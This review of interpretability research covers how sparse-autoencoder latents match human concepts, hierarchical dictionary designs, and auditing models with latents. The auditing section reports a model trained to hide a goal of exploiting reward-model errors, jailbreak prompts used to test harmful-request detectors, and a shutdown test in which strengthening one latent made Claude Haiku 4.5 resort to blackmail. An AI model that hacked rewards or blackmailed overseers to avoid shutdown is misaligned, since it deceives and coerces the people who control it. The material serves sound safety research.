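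A model may use a concept that people lack and so can't search for by name. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proposes looking for the missing concept's effect on the concepts people do have. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who goes down towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both, which looks like a contradiction to someone without the concept of depth.

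The proposed measure compares two known concepts, *r* and *l*, with an SAE latent *j*. Let *Z* be the similarity between the known concepts and *S* the similarity of each to the latent. The three are *frustrated* if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

For example, the two known concepts might be opposed, with a similarity of −0.5, while their similarities to the latent are 0.6 and 0.7. The product of 0.6 and 0.7 is positive, so its sign disagrees with that of −0.5, and the amount of frustration is the product, 0.42. The score for a pair of concepts comes from the latent that produces the most frustration. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect a particular decision, such as whether a headline is sarcastic. The method didn't work without this weighting.

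Parisini and colleagues tested this on 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment are opposed, but both increase with intensity. A model that had learned only positive and negative sentiment had higher frustration than one that had also learned intensity. Frustration was also higher for photographs of gulls and terns when the researchers left out the concept of wing pattern.

These are small demonstrations. The difference was barely statistically significant in each case (p = 0.0488), and the researchers knew which concept was missing because they had removed it. Intensity and wing pattern are also familiar to people. The method may be able to show an overseer that a list of concepts is incomplete, but it hasn't yet uncovered a concept that people didn't already have.

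### Can people name what latents detect?

Researchers can ask people directly whether a latent's boundaries make sense to them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this for six image models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using answers from 377 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a latent, with heat maps showing where it responded, and an artificial image made to activate it. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to respond. Others described in their own words what it detects.

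Two of the models had learned from images with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large image collections without a fixed list of categories. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people's clicks scored 86 for the larger labelled model and between 71 and 80 for the foundation models, which were about the same size. People's descriptions also agreed less with one another for the foundation models. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was highest for DINOv2, whose latents were the hardest to locate.

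The foundation models were generally better at classifying images, but their latents were harder to understand. This is evidence against a simple form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which more capable models have more human-like concepts. Colin and colleagues suggest that the generality of foundation models may lead them to learn features that people can't easily understand. Labels could also explain part of the difference, since two of the models were trained with them to separate the categories that people use.

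People understood latents best when they responded to small, well-defined parts of an image. Latents were also easier to understand in models that represented broad similarities the way people do, for instance by placing a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass. Matching people on finer distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, made no clear difference. This suggests that broad similarities matter more than fine ones, but with only six models, one unusual model could change the correlations.

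For language models, a program usually writes the description of each latent, and it can describe a familiar human category when the latent's actual boundary is different. Ronge and colleagues examined automatically labelled latents of Llama 3.1 8B. One latent for coffee worked well in English, German and Japanese, although it missed specialised words such as "ristretto". Another, in a later layer, was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". A latent with a label about Morocco also responded to "mor" in other words. Another, labelled as detecting exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on the exposure of a photograph.

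The researchers checked the coffee label by suppressing the latent while the model completed a sentence about a funeral. The model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead. The latent therefore had a consistent effect on a string of letters rather than on a concept. An overseer who trusted the label would expect suppressing the latent to have no effect on a sentence about a funeral.

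Ronge and colleagues picked these cases to show what can go wrong, and don't estimate how common such cases are. They also found latents for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists that matched their labels. Still, a few sentences mentioning coffins and cameras were enough to reveal the bad labels.

### Basic-level names without basic-level latents

Sawyer and colleagues showed 28,250 photographs to two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, and asked them to describe the main subject of each in as few words as possible. The photographs came from 565 everyday categories, such as *airplane* and *anchor*, which the researchers treated as basic. Llama used the category's name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%.

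When the researchers then asked the models to answer as an expert on whatever the picture showed, the rates fell to 54% and 49%. Sawyer and colleagues see a parallel with human experts, who use basic names less often in their own field.

The evidence for a human-like preference for basic names is weaker than it looks. The students in Rosch's study gave basic names almost 99% of the time, though their task was different. An answer without the expected word could be a synonym or a mistake, so a fall in basic names doesn't show that the models used narrower ones. In the expert condition, the models first had to name their supposed profession twice, which used part of their 30-token limit.

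Even if a model always used basic names, that wouldn't show that it has basic-level latents. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for each of twenty breeds of dog and none for dogs in general. If each breed latent makes the word "dog" more likely, the model will call every dog a dog. It can learn this from captions, because people write "dog" under pictures of all twenty breeds. Asking the model to answer as an expert might likewise change only the word it chooses, and not which latents are active on the picture. Sawyer and colleagues didn't examine activations, so we can't tell from their results whether the models also categorised the pictures differently. Researchers could test this by recording which latents are active on the same pictures under both instructions.

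## Can a dictionary be trained to hold several levels at once?

If a dictionary has a latent for each breed of dog, sparse training does little to preserve a latent for dogs in general. Since 2025, researchers have tried to make one dictionary hold both a broad "parent" latent, such as *dog*, and a narrower "child" latent, such as *labrador*, by changing the SAE's loss or design. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and found that most of the hierarchies were shallow.

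### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once. The smallest might consist of the first 1,000 latents, the next of the first 4,000, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each one has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

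$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here *M* is the set of dictionary sizes and *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. A further term keeps latents from going unused. The early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards common, general concepts and leaves the details to later ones.

An example with birds and robins shows why nested training discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary has only a *bird* latent, the full one also has a *robin* latent, and the bird and robin directions are perpendicular with length one. In an ordinary SAE, the bird latent can stay inactive on robins without losing accuracy. In the nested version, switching it off on a robin raises the small dictionary's squared error from 1 to 2. Using one fewer active latent therefore lowers the loss only if the sparsity penalty per active latent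 is above 1, whereas any penalty above zero is enough in an ordinary SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial activations built from a tree of features. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents went inactive when their children were active, but in the Matryoshka SAE the parents stayed active. They also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because another latent responded to that name instead.

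On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs with the same L0. They also did better when researchers used a few latents to recognise a labelled concept or remove one from the model's activations. These advantages usually held or grew as the dictionaries got larger, while other designs often got worse. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train.

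The small inner dictionaries may also cause feature hedging. In the earlier example, with robins on 10% of inputs and other birds on 30%, a lone bird latent turned 17 degrees towards the robin direction. If that latent is the inner dictionary and a robin latent completes the outer one, the two errors add up to

$$0.6\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

without any price for active latents. The total is lowest at about 9 degrees, so nesting roughly halves the mixing but doesn't remove it. Nesting doesn't guarantee reproducible latents either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the most useful ones may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

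A variant nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) designed it for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. In the version that Grandien and colleagues tested, the SAE reconstructs each activation eight times, first using the 64 most active latents, then the top 128, and so on until all 6,144 can take part. The reconstruction from 64 latents counts most in the loss. A parent latent outside the top 64 can still improve the later reconstructions, so keeping it responsive on its children's cases can lower the loss.

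### Building the levels into the network

Matryoshka training orders the latents but doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds that link into the network. The paper starts from a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that language models represent *corgi* as a *dog* direction plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing parts for all breeds lie in a space with few dimensions.

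The two-level SAE has an ordinary Top-K SAE at the top and a tiny SAE, with 16 or 64 latents, attached to each top-level latent. The tiny SAE runs only when its parent latent is active, and it selects exactly one child latent. The loss includes the full reconstruction error plus a tenth of the error from reconstructing with the top level alone. Without the second term, a parent might do nothing except switch on its children.

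Muchane and colleagues trained two-level SAEs on a billion Gemma-2-2B activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages. These SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ordinary SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, with little extra computation. They also had less absorption in the first-letter test and fewer duplicate latents for different languages. The researchers compared the eight most active latents at the end of an English sentence with those for its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. Some of the gain in reconstruction may come from using more latents. With 32 active parents and one child each, a two-level SAE can use 64 latents on an input, while the ordinary SAE used 32.

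The examples from this design look hierarchical, but they don't always form a taxonomy. A latent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. A latent for airports has children for American airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports, and only the first is a kind of airport.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the SAE selects latents. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, but this design uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects them one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. If the bird latent comes first, the remainder has no bird component, so the next latent has to describe something else, such as what makes this bird a robin. On artificial data with a known tree of features, this design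 preserved the relations within and between levels better than the other SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs. It can also keep adding latents after training, and each one improves the reconstruction.

But the sequence works only if the broad latent comes first. Suppose the dictionary also has a latent for the bird and robin directions combined, as it would after absorption. On a robin, that latent scores 1.41 and the bird latent scores 1, so the algorithm picks the combined latent, which leaves nothing for the bird latent to explain. This may be why matching pursuit did badly on GPT-2 Small in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026). Although it reconstructed activations more accurately than the other designs, it had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary Top-K SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret.

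Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE arranges latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent in a later layer to a parent in an earlier one. A child can be active only when its parent is. Each layer, together with the earlier layers, has to reconstruct the activation, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand training steps, the procedure takes children that are no longer active and moves them to parents that are active often or leave large errors.

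The team found that two latents can be active together without being parent and child in any meaningful sense. One latent in a Tree SAE responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It was also weakly active whenever a latent for American political parties was, so a test based only on joint activity classified *political parties* as a child of *time*. Another latent was active on a fifth of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it counted as the parent of most of the interpretable latents.

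Cao and colleagues therefore also train a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and require both the parent and the child to point towards it. Direction alone isn't enough either. A latent for prefixes such as "mono" and "poly" was closer to the probe for *Monday* than the time latent was, presumably because "Monday" begins with "Mon".

Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs, partly because their training was designed with those conditions in mind. On more neutral tests, Tree SAEs avoided absorption about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately. But the rigid structure of Tree SAEs left more latents unused, and some parents and children were still unrelated.

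### Six designs on the same images

Each of these teams used its own tests, so Grandien and colleagues set out requirements for any hierarchy of latents. People should be able to understand each latent. Children should be more specific than their parent and similar to one another. When an image activates a latent for tennis rackets, it should also activate the parent latent, *tennis*, on average at least as strongly. When *tennis* is active, one of its children should usually be active too, because few images show tennis without showing some specific part of it. Stronger activity in the children should go with stronger activity in the parent.

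The researchers trained the SAEs on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma 4. They tested an ordinary Top-K SAE, four of the designs above, and a sixth design that applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of latents. They did not test the Tree SAE. Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents.

Only the two-level SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the team used a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, which links a parent to a child if the parent is active on nearly all of the child's images. Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, with more weight on images that activate the child strongly. They then removed very small families and latents with hundreds of children. These are the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

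| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Top-K | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Separate groups | 974 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Two-level | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

Most of the hierarchies had two levels and almost nothing below them. Matching pursuit had no hierarchy, because it rarely activates similar latents together. Only nested sparsity had many latents at the third level or deeper, and they made up about a third of its hierarchy. Its lead was much smaller on DINOv2, where 16% of its latents were that deep, compared with 12% for the ordinary SAE.

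The researchers also measured how specific each latent was by how similar the images that activated it were to one another. Second-level latents were clearly more specific than first-level ones, but deeper latents were hardly more specific than those at the second level. About 1,700 latents overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the images that activated either one activated both. Many of the deeper latents may therefore be near-duplicates rather than finer categories.

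Nested dictionary sizes, the original Matryoshka design, produced mostly abstract latents, and child latents were no more specific than their parents. This is possibly because the smallest inner dictionary had only 96 latents, while 64 latents could be active on each image. The early latents could have taken most of those 64 places and left few for specific ones. The version that Bussmann and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B may not have had this problem.

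In the two-level SAE, parents and children were active together as intended, but the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents, whereas about half would be by chance. For example, one parent responded to living rooms and kitchens, but the images that most activated one of its children had nothing visible in common. The design may be part of the reason, since it selects a child for every active parent even when none of its 16 children fits. Muchane and colleagues' examples make the design look better, but they chose cases from text in which the child was strongly active. Their dictionaries also had thousands of parents, while the one for images had 361. The design might therefore work better on language than it did on images.

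### Parents that fade

In hard absorption, a parent fails by being inactive on some of its child's cases. Grandien and colleagues also describe *soft* absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The earlier proof, in which the bird latent's encoder subtracts δ times the robin direction, shows how this can happen. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the bird direction always has a strength of 1. If the robin direction has strengths of 0.4, 1 and 1.6 in three pictures, the bird latent has strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The bird latent is weakest on the clearest robin, but a test for hard absorption would not detect this because the latent is active on all three pictures.

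In every design that produced a hierarchy for CLIP, parent and child features tended to strengthen together on average, but in each design a substantial number of parents weakened as their children strengthened. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but didn't prevent soft absorption. As a result, a parent could fall below an overseer's fixed alarm threshold in the cases where a specific danger is most obvious. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

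A parent latent that is weaker than its child isn't always a fault. The nested-sparsity SAE had a latent for birds, with a latent for chickens below it and latents for roosters, hens and eggs below that. A picture can clearly show an egg without showing whether it came from a chicken, so the egg latent can reasonably be stronger than the chicken latent.

The same family of birds included angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another parent, *pool*, had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A swimming pool and a billiard table look nothing alike, but CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. Both families are easy to understand once someone looks at the pictures, but neither matches a category people would use to classify things. Other families had no such explanation. One, automatically labeled "asheville", contained birds in flight, plants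 and pictures of the moon.

These tests are limited to images, and a program measures how specific a latent is by comparing image representations. The researchers checked that measure on ImageNet, a photo collection with a hierarchy made by people, and the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. But no one judged the learned hierarchies as a whole.

### Grouping latents after training

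Researchers can also train an ordinary dictionary and look for levels in it afterwards. Latents that are active together may form a cluster, as the fragments of the temperature scale did, or one latent may activate almost only on tokens that also activate another. Zhang and colleagues studied this second pattern in 269,580 latents from the 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They treated one latent as the child of another if at least 70% of the tokens that activated the first also activated the second.

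A latent's position in this order was a poor guide to its meaning. Among latents of similar size, parents, children and latents with no relatives were about equally easy to describe. Whether a child was a subtype of its parent depended mostly on how broad the parent was. When the parent was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, the child was a subtype in 70% of the pairs tested. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN came under one for news media. When the parent was active on more than 10% of tokens, the child was a subtype in only 3% of pairs. Because 87% of children had such a broad parent, most of the apparent hierarchy came from latents active on a large share of all text. An overseer would do better to ignore those latents and look for the narrowest parent.

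Sparsity also affects how hierarchical a dictionary looks. In Zhang and colleagues' Top-K dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the latent for a letter was active in 41% of the cases where its narrower latents were active when L0 was 40. This rose to 91% at an L0 of 160 and 99% at 640. But at 640, a typical letter latent also covered at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters. High coverage of the narrower latents may therefore mean only that the broader latent is active on too many tokens.

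The intersection of two latents, meaning the tokens that activate both, can form a category that no single latent has. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together far more often than chance, and in 31% of them a simple rule described the shared tokens well. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of the word "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting, and their shared tokens were verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". When asked whether an intersection captured what its two latents had in common, a language model said yes for 38% of the well-described intersections and 37% of the others. Its answers therefore did not help identify the good groups, and a plausible name does not guarantee that a group is good.

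Another approach starts from human categories and collects latents for each. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) does this for parts of speech such as nouns and adjectives. Adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activated more latents in the adjective group. But some groups may only reflect particular word forms. If a part of speech has only a few fixed words, one or two latents for each word can cover it without any latent for the part of speech itself.

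People also group latents by hand when they draw a circuit as an attribution graph. The graph for a single prompt can contain too many latents to read, so researchers merge those with similar meanings and roles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They merged several latents related to Texas into one node, which let them show a step from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They grouped latents at the level of a state because the question was about state capitals, but someone studying how the model reasons about climate might have merged the same latents with those for neighbouring states.

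### Who chooses the level?

Automatic methods also depend on people's choices, but those choices are harder to see. In the made-up taxonomy of furniture and vehicles, a Matryoshka SAE would start with the basic categories only if someone knew to give it an inner dictionary of four latents. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. The first layer of the four-layer Tree SAE had 1,536 latents because that is twice the length of an activation in GPT-2 Small, not because of any count of broad concepts.

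The two-level SAE likewise gives every parent the same number of children, however many natural subtypes its concept has. Grandien and colleagues chose their 90% threshold as a compromise between consistent parents and a large hierarchy. Other thresholds changed how many latents had a place in the hierarchy, but mostly didn't affect how the designs compared. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the inner dictionary sizes at random for each training batch. This avoids fixed levels, but it leaves a gradual order from broad to narrow, and an overseer still has to decide where in that order to stop.

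The overseer has to define some groups of latents. The members of a goal-derived category, such as help with building a weapon, may seldom appear in the same text, and their latents may not have similar directions. A method that groups latents by joint activity or similar directions is then unlikely to put them together, even if the dictionary has a good latent for each member.

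## What does a mismatch cost someone auditing a model?

An auditor who has to group latents by hand could sometimes skip the dictionary and train a simple classifier on the model's activations, if they have labelled examples of the concept. How much a mismatch matters therefore depends on what the auditor knows before the audit begins.

### Detecting a concept the auditor already has

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical safety task, recognising when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful. Some harmful requests came with *jailbreaks*, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests included dangerous text but only asked, for instance, how many words were in it. The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks the detectors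 hadn't seen.

A linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, was almost perfect even on new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes that combined 5 to 20 latents came close to the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on new ones. The SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's replies, so the team trained them further on real conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. After these and similar results from other groups, the team cut back its work on improving SAEs.

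Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the same comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

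They then asked whether adding SAE classifiers would help someone who already had five standard methods. With plenty of data, this person would have picked the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results overall. SAEs also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong.

An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues identified a possible reason. When every method used only the last token of a text, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but this fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use the whole text. Most of the apparent advantage had come from giving only the SAE classifiers access to the whole text.

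Other comparisons had similar results. *Position* describes a study of 500 concepts in which four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted how far off the model's estimate of a particle's direction would be, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for that property.

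### How much of the gap comes from granularity?

Harmful intent is a goal-derived category, so a dictionary could have good latents for malware and for poison but none for harmful requests in general. That would explain why single latents failed. It could also explain why small groups of latents did worse on new prompts, since latents that cover the harmful requests in the training set may not cover other kinds.

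Smith and colleagues consider this possibility, but they also suggest that the model may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so the probe could draw on every latent in the dictionary. This probe still did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations. That part of the gap comes from information the dictionary lost, and regrouping the latents wouldn't recover it.

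Granularity was clearly the problem in one task that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. If a latent never gives a false alarm, an AUC of 0.64 means it is active on just 28% of the sentences it should detect. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that its response depended on language.

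If latents were generally too fine or too coarse, changing the dictionary size should make a large difference. In this study it made little, while a higher L0 and more latents per classifier both helped. But a classifier with 128 latents can combine the latents that a concept was split into, so this is weaker evidence against a mismatch in granularity than it seems. Dictionary size may matter much more to a person who reads one latent at a time. Newer types of SAE, including the Matryoshka design that reduces absorption, were at best slightly better, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

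Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objects that these experiments are a poor test of dictionaries, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers. A classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalize to new data. In the same online discussion, a reader imagined a model with its own slightly different concept of harmful intent, "schmarmful" intent. A latent that captured this concept perfectly would match human labels less well than a classifier trained on them, but it might better predict which requests the model refuses. Smith and colleagues scored detectors against human labels whether or not the model refused, so their test would count such a latent as a failure. That is the right result for a filter that has to apply a human rule, but it may not be for an auditor trying to understand the model.

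Marks also describes a case where the auditor knows the concept but can't train a classifier for it. A model might report what it believes or what it thinks the auditor believes. On questions the auditor can check, the two answers usually coincide, so there may be no labelled examples that separate them. With a dictionary, the auditor could look for latents related to one mechanism and not the other. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used this approach to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender. They read descriptions of the latents and removed the gender-related ones, without using any data labelled for gender. Others later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. In harder cases, the approach depends on latents narrow enough to separate the two mechanisms and labelled accurately enough for the auditor to choose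 between them.

### Finding a concept nobody has listed

*Position* offers an explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. The negative results come from tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", while the positive results come from tasks in which the concept is the answer, as in "What makes people click on a headline?". The answer may be a concept as ordinary as surprise, unknown only in the sense that nobody had connected it with the question. Three of the people who make this argument, Kenny Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, also proposed the theory of atomic features.

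Their main evidence is a study in which Rajiv Movva and colleagues looked for what predicts outcomes such as clicks on headlines. Movva's team trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a particular subject attract more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older topic-finding methods, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In a related study of the human ratings used to train chatbots, researchers used latents to discover that raters tended to favour toxic responses and mark down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability, which are the sort of unexpected problems an audit of training data should find.

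In the other main example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The opening line ended with "grab it", and the model's next line ended with "rabbit". A latent for rabbits was active before the model had written any of that line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. *Position* points out that a latent for all animals would not have settled whether the model had planned the rhyme. Here a narrow latent was more useful than a basic-level one like *animal* or *bird*.

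Errors in latents also matter less for discovery. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that activates on only a fifth of the relevant headlines can still lead them to the right hypothesis, even though it would miss four cases in five as a detector. But labeling the data protects only against false leads. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, researchers have no prompt to look for it.

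Latents that are too narrow can also hide a real pattern. Suppose headlines about protest get more clicks, and a single latent covers 1,000 of them. The difference in clicks from other headlines might be six standard errors, which is very strong evidence. If ten latents cover 100 headlines each, each difference is the same size but its standard error is about three times as large. Each difference is then only 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and testing ten times as many latents calls for a stricter threshold. A researcher would miss the pattern unless they grouped the narrow latents before testing.

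SAEs can help auditors find flaws in a dataset, but they may not be needed for this. While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected the flaw, and doubt that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws, such as a collection in which AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. But they could also find this flaw by running an ordinary classifier over a large body of text and reading the passages where it scored highest.

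A latent that seems meaningful also doesn't prove that training discovered anything. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with either the directions or the activation patterns constrained to random values, and their latents were about as interpretable as those of fully trained SAEs. This is a bigger problem for an auditor who only reads a list of labels than for studies that test each hypothesis on new data.

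### What auditors have done with latents

The best-known test of auditing with latents is a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The teams' methods included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour, and analysis of its training data.

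Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative to latents in this game. He had expected the training data to be harder to understand without looking inside the model. The game therefore shows that a successful audit can include latents, but not that the auditors needed them. It also didn't compare broad latents with narrow ones.

Anthropic also uses latents when it audits its own models. According to the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important latents that are active there. They often look for latents that correspond to general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other transcripts for the same latents or trace their effects in a graph. In the audit in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card,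 they used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. Anthropic reports that such workarounds have had varying success and that studying transcripts through latents remains unwieldy.

This procedure starts from a behaviour, so the latents help explain a problem that somebody has already noticed. Simpler tools may also work better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods.

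Even at the right level of generality, auditors can have trouble choosing the right latent, because a model may use two equally specific latents for different purposes. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues describe two such latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both responded to the word "green" and made green-related words more likely. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from green to red, and suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent mattered when the question was about the code that represents green on a web page.

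The team found the same problem with latents for desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Several latents had similar labels and examples, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. The latents differed in which later latents they influenced. The effective one influenced latents about acting on desperation, while the others influenced latents about discussing it. This resembles Chalmers's point that a system can represent the same content with different attitudes. No change in dictionary size would make the difference visible in the examples.

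Information about later latents helped only modestly in a broader test. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the members of ten groups of similar latents by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the activating examples alone. Adding the later latents improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each latent promoted improved it to 0.355. Most auditors read activating examples, but here the rankings based on them alone were barely better than random. However, the researchers deliberately made the test difficult by choosing latents that looked alike.

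### Fifty thousand activations or a hundred

An auditor also has a lot to read. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply has 50,000 activations. Many concern grammar or particular word choices, which Anthropic calls "boring" for safety purposes.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce this by averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the model. They then train an SAE to reconstruct the average:

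$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t$$

Here *T* is the set of tokens in the turn and *xₜ* is the activation on token *t*. With 100 active latents, the auditor now has 100 activations to read, however long the reply is.

Averaging also changes what the latents represent. Suppose a direction for the topic of a reply has a strength of 1 on all 500 tokens, and a direction for one word has a strength of 5 on a single token. In the average, the topic's strength is still 1, but the word's is only 0.01. The SAE therefore mostly learns properties that persist through the reply, such as its subject, tone and purpose.

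In one example, a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The averaged SAE had a latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which would be much more useful to an auditor. A good test of this label is whether the latent stays inactive when the model answers correctly. If it doesn't, it may only detect a type of puzzle that models often get wrong. The example also shows that a latent can describe a whole reply and still be about a very narrow subject, so averaging doesn't move latents up a taxonomy from *robin* to *bird*.

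The researchers compared averaged and ordinary latents by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge lists of equal length for 2,000 replies. It preferred the averaged latents as a fuller description 77% of the time according to Anthropic's summary, and 79.7% according to the full paper. When it had to pick the right reply from ten using only the labels, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones. Ordinary latents preserve distinctive words, which make a reply easy to identify but reveal less about its general character.

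The preference for averaged latents ranged from 51% to 84% with other judges and prompting methods, so it is less certain than the figure suggests. The judge also compared the lists with a summary of properties such as tone, intended audience and level of confidence, which favours latents for general properties. No people took part in the comparison. Der and colleagues found the same ranking, with smaller differences, when they measured the similarity between labels and summaries numerically.

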